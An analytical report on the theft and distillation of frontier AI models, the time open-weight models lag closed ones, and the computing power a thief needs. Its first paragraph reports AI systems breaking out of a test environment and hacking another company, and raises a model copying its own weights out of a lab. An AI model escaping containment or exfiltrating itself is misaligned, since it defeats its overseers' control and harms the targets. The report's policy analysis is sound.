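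The labs have one advantage over most victims, because they have the best models before anyone else and can use them to find and fix their own security flaws. This may not fully offset the help AI gives attackers. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The yearly risk of theft has probably risen for any lab that stayed at the same level of security during 2026, though nobody can say by how much. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) describes AI systems that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, which raises the possibility of a model copying its own weights out of a lab.

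### What companies would have to disclose

A company can't prove that nobody has ever copied its weights, but it could show how likely it is to notice a theft. It could hire outsiders to try to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the real one, then publish how many attempts it caught. If it caught 18 out of 20 and had to announce every real theft it discovered, *d*, the chance that a theft becomes public, would be about 90% for thieves no better than the testers. The absence of an announcement would then be evidence that no such thief had succeeded.

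Existing rules fall well short of that. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A spy agency that quietly ran a stolen model would probably never trigger a report. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter. Companies that sign it agree to report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. But the reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may never see them.

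The AI Office could publish a yearly count of confirmed thefts without naming the victims or explaining how the thieves got in. Even a count of zero would be informative if each company also published the results of its drills. The count would still be a minimum, because an intelligence agency that learned of a theft by spying on the thief would usually want to keep it secret to protect its source.

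## How much of a model distillation recovers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Anyone with an account can collect a model's answers and do this, whereas copying its weights requires getting into the developer's systems. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and competitors can do much the same from outside.

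### Two ways to learn from a teacher

A developer that owns both models can read the probability the teacher gives each token in its vocabulary, and adjust the student's weights until the student's probabilities come close. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) ÷ q(y))

Here *p*(*y*) is the teacher's probability for token *y*, *q*(*y*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.20. Some developers swap *p* and *q*, a variant that Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* also covers. The version above mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to words the teacher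 gives high probability, while the swapped version mainly penalises it for giving high probability to words the teacher gives low probability.

Outsiders usually get only the text of the answer. They can still fine-tune a student on it, using the ordinary training loss, −log *q*(*y*), for each token the teacher chose. Over many samples, the average loss is

average of −log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(*p*) is the randomness in the teacher's own choices, which the student can't change. So fine-tuning on answers pushes the student towards the same target, but the outsider sees one draw at each step while the owner sees all the odds. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, cites a comparison in which matching the probabilities worked significantly better than plain fine-tuning.

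An owner can also have the student write its own answers and use the teacher's probabilities to correct every token. The student learns much less from each attempt in reinforcement learning, which typically gives one score for the whole attempt. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, reported better results with the teacher's corrections than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the chip time, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). A competitor can't use this method with a closed model unless the seller reveals the probabilities.

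### Copying abilities without the weights

Neither method gives the student the teacher's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered some of a model's weights from its outputs. A model's last layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, so the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. The researchers collected enough scores to work out *h* for two small OpenAI models and recover the last layer, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed what their services reveal.

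In a model with GPT-3's dimensions, that layer holds about a third of 1% of the weights. Researchers have also extracted whole networks through queries, but only tiny ones. One had about 100,000 parameters, and Kimi K3 has 28 million times as many.

A competitor doesn't need the exact weights, because very different weights can produce nearly the same behaviour. The value of distillation to a competitor depends on how many of the teacher model's abilities the student model acquires, and how much it would have cost to develop them another way.

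*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four uses of a stronger model. The first is to generate synthetic data, such as problems, scenarios and worked solutions, for the student model to train on. Developers want this data because the supply of good text on the internet is limited.

Another use is to collect reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer. These steps show a method for solving hard problems, which a student model learns little about from the answers alone.

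A developer can also use the stronger model to remove duplicates, junk and solutions with subtle mistakes from existing data. The student may then benefit from the teacher's judgement without training on text the teacher generated.

The fourth use is grading during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a model has translated a large codebase into another programming language without breaking anything.

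These uses complement one another. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it tries 16 times, it has less than a 2% chance of producing even one success to learn from. If fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%, and reinforcement learning can then raise the success rate further.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

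In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms. It attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", based partly on technical data about the requests.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
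| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune its reasoning model R1. Even a third of the total would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is about one order of magnitude, though CNAS calls the difference "orders of magnitude". If each company's exchanges averaged the same length, MiniMax got 120 to 325 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than R1's fine-tuning set. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected, and CNAS expects the volume across all American providers to be far larger.

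On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a longer list of accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies badly wanted the data but don't show how much it improved their models. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, though SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no direct evidence of state direction.

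Some of the agencies' claims are hard to accept as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out in the second half of 2025, after the original R1 and V3, so they could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher.

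The agencies say Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' software engineering and customer service. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of the largest campaign against Claude. A Chinese embassy spokesman denied the agencies' allegations, calling them a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

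Some Chinese researchers openly describe distilling US models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had earlier turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages. The same team warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

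### From borrowed style to borrowed reasoning

Early distillation looked more successful than it was. In March 2023 a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, for under $600. The result, Alpaca, did about as well as the OpenAI model in a small blind comparison.

Two months later, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested models of this kind more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters liked the models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's. But even with 150 million tokens of imitation data, the imitation models scored hardly better than their base models on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. Using a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

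Reasoning models changed this because they write out a method that the student model can copy. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and several smaller models that it had trained on R1's solutions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and an advanced science test, GPQA. "Size" means the number of parameters each model uses per token.

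| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much of its teacher's ability a student recovers depends heavily on the test. The smallest student's score was 86% of R1's on MATH but only 36% of R1's on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four choices and guessing earns 25%, the smallest student's margin over guessing was less than a fifth of R1's. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

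The students didn't get all of this from R1, since they began as Qwen models that could already do a good deal of mathematics. DeepSeek's paper reports that the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA after a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The distilled version scored about 26 points higher on AIME, 7 on GPQA and 3 on MATH. A better reinforcement learning run might have narrowed these gaps.

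*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that distillation mainly made small student models reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. The students wrote their own attempts and learned from a teacher's corrections. In all 27 combinations of method, model size and test, the trained student solved fewer problems in a single attempt than the untrained one had solved at least once over many attempts. Problems the student had never solved before accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement. The finding may be less true of large students, or of students that train directly on the teacher's solutions and so see methods they wouldn't have tried.

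Distillation can also save a lot of computing power, though the estimates are rough. On MATH, the R1 students matched models with orders of magnitude more pretraining, but on GPQA the saving was only severalfold. Epoch AI also considers Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

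Distillation would help a great deal, but not enough to cancel the American leaders' advantage. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

These measurements may overstate how much an outsider can recover through distillation. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, while the leading American companies hide most of their models' reasoning. Student models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse when a task requires recalling many facts.

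### The main reason, or one of several

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the first view supports tighter restrictions on China and the second protects Chinese companies' reputation.

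The chairmen of two US House committees agreed with the official in November. According to the House Homeland Security Committee report, much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. The White House had been more restrained in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign developers who distil American models can't replicate their full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

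Companies' willingness to pay for distillation is weak evidence that they gain much from it. CNAS thinks the gain is large because well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't otherwise go to so much trouble, but a company would pay for distillation even if it expected only a modest improvement. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens cost $4 million, while a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions.

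Lambert thinks distillation helps most in the early stages of fine-tuning, especially when a company moves into an unfamiliar field, such as research physics. The later stages use more data, more filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning, and he argues that as companies spend more on them, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final result. He also doubts that Chinese companies gain much by using the strongest Claude models as graders, which is expensive and gives messy results. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, some of which were grading tasks, look like a small experiment. Lambert works on open models and so has a stake in their reputation, but he still says in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that distillation helps Chinese companies raise their benchmark scores, though it is "not a panacea".

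If Epoch AI's guess is right, the official and the critics may disagree less than they seem to. A threefold saving closes about half of a tenfold gap, measured in orders of magnitude, and a fivefold saving closes about 70%. Distillation could then be the largest single factor without closing the gap alone. But American companies also train new models on the outputs of their old ones, so part of the benefit goes to both sides and leaves the gap unchanged. The evidence supports calling distillation an important cause of Chinese progress, but not ranking it first.

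Comparing Chinese and American models won't show how much distillation recovers. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, because science and coding skills may be easier to extract. But the pattern could also arise if Chinese developers devoted scarce computing power to the skills that customers pay for.

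A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says outside analysts can't do this for any Chinese company, because they have neither its base model nor its training data, and the distilled answers came from several American providers. Full-scale runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A smaller version seems feasible. Researchers could take an open base model and fine-tune one copy on a frontier model's answers. They would give a second copy the best data they could make without that teacher, and both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning. The fair comparison is with the best alternative, because a company that couldn't distil wouldn't simply leave a hole in its training data. The researchers would then increase the computing power spent on the second copy until it did as well as the first on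 new tests that neither had seen:

gain = computing power without the teacher ÷ computing power with it

They would have to repeat this at several model sizes, with and without access to the teacher's reasoning. This should cost far less than a frontier run because the expensive pretraining is already done. The design would miss any benefit from using distilled data in pretraining. Anthropic is in an unusually good position to help, because it presumably has records of many of the exchanges it described and could train an open model on them. A gain of around 1.5 at the larger sizes would make the official's claim very hard to defend, while a gain of five or more would make it plausible.

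### Defences that customers pay for

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often show a short summary of a model's reasoning instead of all of it. This makes it harder for customers to find out where an answer went wrong, and they generally still pay for the hidden tokens. It also gives only partial protection against distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that student models trained on the summaries that commercial models provide still gained some ability.

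A developer can also change its model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. Allouah and colleagues describe this as a game. Let *v* be how much an answer would help the student learn. For a given loss of quality, the best defence multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(−λ*v*), where λ is the strength of the defence, which makes instructive answers rarer. The student's best response is to weight each answer it receives in proportion to e^(η*v*), so that it learns most from the instructive ones. The two factors cancel if η equals λ, but not perfectly in practice, because the student can only estimate *v* and can't give extra weight to answers it never received.

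Earlier researchers had tested such defences on student models that treated every answer alike. When Allouah and colleagues let the students choose what to concentrate on, their accuracy on mathematics problems rose by roughly half. The best existing defence also made each answer take 2.9 times as long to generate. Allouah and colleagues' faster version took 1.6 times as long and protected somewhat less well, though the loss was smaller than the older tests suggested. A company using it would need about 60% more chip time for the same number of answers, and would presumably pass some of that cost on to its customers.

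The three US agencies advise companies to alter answers only for suspected distillers, for example by giving shallower reasoning, and not to tell them. But distillers are rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,010 heaviest users are distillers, and its detector catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the honest users. Of the 109 flagged accounts, 100 would belong to honest customers, who would unknowingly pay for worse answers. The company could use a stricter test, but it would then catch fewer distillers. The agencies do want companies to tell safety researchers about any changes, which assumes that a company can distinguish researchers from distillers.

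Identity checks make it harder to become a customer but don't change the model's answers. Anthropic has tightened these checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so some of the burden falls on people with little money or time to spare.

### Why selling access gives some of the model away

Defences around the weights file do little to stop distillation, because a distiller takes only what the company means to send out. Redwood Research has proposed upload limits, but a limit low enough to stop distillation would put the company out of business. At four bytes a token, 400 billion tokens come to 1.6 terabytes, slightly more than the whole of Kimi K3. A service that sends out ten million tokens a second produces that much text in about 11 hours, so it would be just over a thousandth of a year's output. Checking that the model wrote each answer doesn't help either,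 because the model did write the answers a distiller collects.

Answers that are useful to customers are usually also useful as training data. A company can hide its model's reasoning and output probabilities, but it still has to deliver what customers pay for, such as a working program. So even if perfect security kept the weights exclusive, others could still copy some of the model's abilities by training on its answers. The copies may also lack the model's refusals, since Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

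Once a student model has learned from a closed model, other models can learn from the student. If the student's developer publishes its weights, anyone can read its full probabilities and reasoning, and use the stronger form of distillation that the closed model's owner had reserved for itself. Each step probably loses some capability, but the owner can no longer refuse anyone access to what the student learned.

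A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model for its own staff or a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, but it then gives up most of the income that was supposed to pay for training. Many companies will prefer to compromise by using a model privately for some months before selling it. This delays copying until the model goes on sale, but copying can start very soon after that. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

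## How quickly a frontier model loses its lead

By most estimates, a model as good as today's best will be available for anyone to download in three to ten months. This delay matters to thieves as well as owners, because a thief who waited could get the same ability for free.

### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting the days between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first closed model to match R1's score.

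The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. An average of the lag over every day includes these waits, so it tends to be longer than an average over release days alone.

All these figures look backwards. They give the age of the closed models that open ones now match, whereas the owner of a new model wants to know when a free rival will appear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has figures that show how far apart the two answers can be. It uses METR's data on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do, and that ratio converts to months like this:

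lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Open models are 0.8 doublings behind, or 4.4 months at that rate. Their own task length doubles every 3.9 months, so they would need only about 3.1 months to reach today's closed level. At those rates they would overtake closed models in about eleven months, which seems optimistic. Mozilla campaigns for open models.

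### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. The general ones use its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Government bodies have made their own estimates, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of the ECI.

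| Measured by | Date | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
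| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. In *are open models catching up*, SemiAnalysis compares models on different tests for each era and treats the same release as the point when open models finally caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, part of a line that OpenAI launched in late 2022. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but it scored 32.2% on a British and American assessment of hacking, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

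The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, probably because developers of open models tune them harder to public tests or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimate. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

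The gap could be larger in ordinary work than in any of these tests. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, the kind on which closed models did best.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months before. The other kind of test uses simulated company networks. A complete attack on one of them would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to manage it. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for hacking even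 when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, but a thief who wanted to break into a real company would care more about them.

None of these figures covers models that companies have kept to themselves. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an equally good open model appears four months after the release, the developer was ahead for seven months. Raschka and Epoch AI both mention this problem, but outsiders can't correct for it.

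### Eight points: four months or seven?

Epoch AI's four-month lag doesn't seem to fit its other numbers. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points. It has also estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing one by the other gives

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

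Most of the disagreement comes from how catching up is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. An open model can therefore count as matching a closed model that probably scores a little higher. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

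The remaining month is probably noise. The 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or about six to nine months at the trend rate. Closed models also improve in jumps, so progress over five months can easily differ from the trend.

Six months is the better estimate for judging the value of exclusive weights, because it measures how long a free model takes to become at least as good. The lenient rule is reasonable for estimating how recently open and closed models were too close to tell apart. Even six months is shorter than CAISI's estimate of eight.

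### Where open models stood in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. A closed model had first reached Ergo's score 177 days earlier, and the leading Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the leading American one. In the full title of *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, had forecast that a frontier open-source model would be released on that date.

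The 93-day lag now represents a larger difference in ability because closed models are improving faster. In the 84 days before a closed model matched Kimi's score, the best closed score rose by less than 14 points. It has since risen by more than 31. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 also scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index.

AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would match the big jumps in hacking ability that came that April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They soon did. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September, about five months after Mythos Preview, an open model was also good at building complete attacks without human help. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably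 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Kimi did about as well on three new networks as a closed model from June, again a lag of about five months.

People who can't run a model of that size have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match a frontier model's performance within a year.

### How long stolen weights stay useful

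A stolen model is worth most between the day the thief gets it working and the day an equally good one is free. For a model that the owner has already released, that is roughly the lag minus the time it takes to steal and deploy the weights. Allowing for private use before release gives

useful life = P + L − A − D

where *P* is how long the owner uses the finished model privately, *L* is the lag after release, *A* is the model's age when the thief gets it, and *D* is the time the thief needs to get it working.

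Suppose the owner keeps a model private for three months after training ends, a free model matches it six months after its release, and a thief needs a month to get stolen weights working. The free model then arrives nine months after training ends. If the thief takes the weights three months after release, the stolen model works from month seven and stays useful for two months. If the thief takes them a month after training ends, it stays useful for seven months. If the free model arrives only three months after release, the late theft is pointless, because the free model is available a month before the stolen one works, but the early theft still gives the thief four months.

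Unreleased models are therefore the better target. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the theft of these models is the real risk to American interests. The piece counts among them the specialised models that companies build to speed up their own AI research and may never sell. No public test would show when a free model had caught up with one of those.

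An unreleased model may be harder to steal, because it runs on fewer machines and the owner doesn't have to send it to partner clouds. RAND expects a top state operation to involve years of preparation, but those years needn't cut into the model's useful life, because a spy agency can get people or software inside a company first and then wait for a model worth taking.

The useful life of stolen weights may be shorter than the formula suggests for a state with strong AI companies. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish the weights until November, and it may have had the model for some time before the release. A Chinese agency that could use Moonshot's private models would gain from a theft only until those models matched the stolen one.

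### When a few weeks are enough

A stolen model's short useful life matters less if the thief needs the model only once. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A thief with the same model could have looked for the same flaws to exploit them, and perhaps left a backdoor in a power company's network that would still work after the model lost its lead.

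Some attacks need even less time. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six versions of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. If only one attacker could do this, they would need the model only for the days or weeks before users got the update.

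A rival that steals the model can also use it to speed up research on its next one. Suppose the stolen model lets the rival work three times as fast for two months. The rival makes six months of progress in that time, a gain of four months, which is more than Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on Raschka's index. If the rival's own model already let it work twice as fast, it would have made four months of progress anyway, so it gains only two months from the theft.

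The owner gets the same help from its model, and gets it earlier. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that closed models keep unlocking more valuable tasks, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". If better models also greatly sped up their owners' research, the lag should be getting longer, but the evidence for that is mixed. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek released R1. But AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days is the shortest release lag that Raschka mentions. A company that keeps its best models private could be extending its lead without any of these measurements showing it.

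## What computing power a copier needs, and how theft would shift advantage

A thief who gets a model while it is still ahead of other models needs chips to run it. A hobbyist may own one suitable chip, while a large state may have the equivalent of a couple of million, so the same file is worth far more to the state.

### The smallest machine that can run the model

A chip can run a model quickly only if the weights are in fast memory attached to it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than any one chip holds, so several chips have to share them. The chips also need room for the cache, which stores intermediate results from each conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text before every new token.

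Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the size of the cache for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. A conversation of 8,500 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens, a length that agents can reach, would take up about 4 gigabytes. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that Kimi K3 needs a cache of similar size.

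| Hardware | Fast memory | Left after loading Kimi K3 | Long conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming chip | 32 GB | Too small (it takes 44) | None |
| Server with eight H200 chips | 1.13 TB | Too small | None |
| Server with eight 192 GB chips | 1.54 TB | 0.14 TB | About 30 |
| Rack of 72 GB200 chips | 13.4 TB | 12 TB | About 2,900 |

Together, nine of the larger servers have as many chips as the rack but room for only about a tenth as many conversations, because each server has to hold its own copy of the weights.

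The chips also need fast links. The parameters that Kimi K3 selects for a token may be on any of the chips, so the chips have to exchange results repeatedly as the token passes through the layers. Two H200 servers together have enough memory, but the cables between them are much slower than the links inside each one. The slower cables matter in China because the United States has never approved the 72-chip racks for export there. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, sells a system that links 384 of its own chips.

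A copier also needs efficient serving software, which lets the chips read the weights once per step and use them for every conversation in progress. A single conversation gets at most a few hundred tokens a second from a rack, but Epoch AI estimates that the same rack can produce 400,000 a second when it handles many short requests to K2.6 together. Most sellers probably also use a small draft model to predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one step. This multiplies output by 1.6 to 2. A thief who copied only the main file would have to train a draft model to get this gain. All this is harder on Chinese chips, whose software Epoch AI found "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

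### Running it at the owner's scale

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of its GB200 and GB300 chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that these racks could generate 20 billion output tokens a second with K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000.

A service that sends out ten million tokens a second, like the one in the upload-limit example, would need 24 racks (about 1,700 chips) for short requests and about 960 racks (69,000 chips) for long ones. Kimi K3 uses more parameters for each token than K2.6 does, so it would need even more chips.

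The leading companies are bigger than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research and training as well as inference. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

A thief without enough chips could try to rent them, but the market is getting tighter, and the scarcer chips become, the less a stolen file is worth to someone who has none. Epoch AI puts world demand at somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. It doesn't know how large the models behind that demand are, so the comparison is loose. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives a faster figure for capacity to run agents. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for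 medium-length requests was 6 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025. If demand was 1 billion at that time, it would overtake capacity in 20 months at the slower rate of capacity growth and 28 months at the faster one. For the longest requests, it may already have.

### What different thieves could do

An individual could keep Kimi K3 on a home computer's drive and read the parameters as needed, about 52 gigabytes per token. At 7 gigabytes a second, a good speed for such a drive, each token would take over seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours. The best free model that fits on one gaming chip is far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that it is at most a year behind the frontier.

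If the eight larger chips cost $5 an hour each, criminals could rent a server for $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. It could run about 30 long sessions at once. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours to take over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Even if a stolen model needed two days for each such attack on this hardware, the group could finish about 15 a day. Fewer would succeed against real companies, which have people watching their networks, but few gangs would need more computing power than this.

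A company with 2,000 of the newest chips could handle short requests from many customers, at least with a model the size of K2.6. But it would probably keep a stolen model for its own programming and research, which take long sessions, and 2,000 chips can support far fewer of those.

States have the most chips, though very unequal numbers of them.

### The gap between the United States and China

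The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, contains. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the computers could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two seemed likely to match it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

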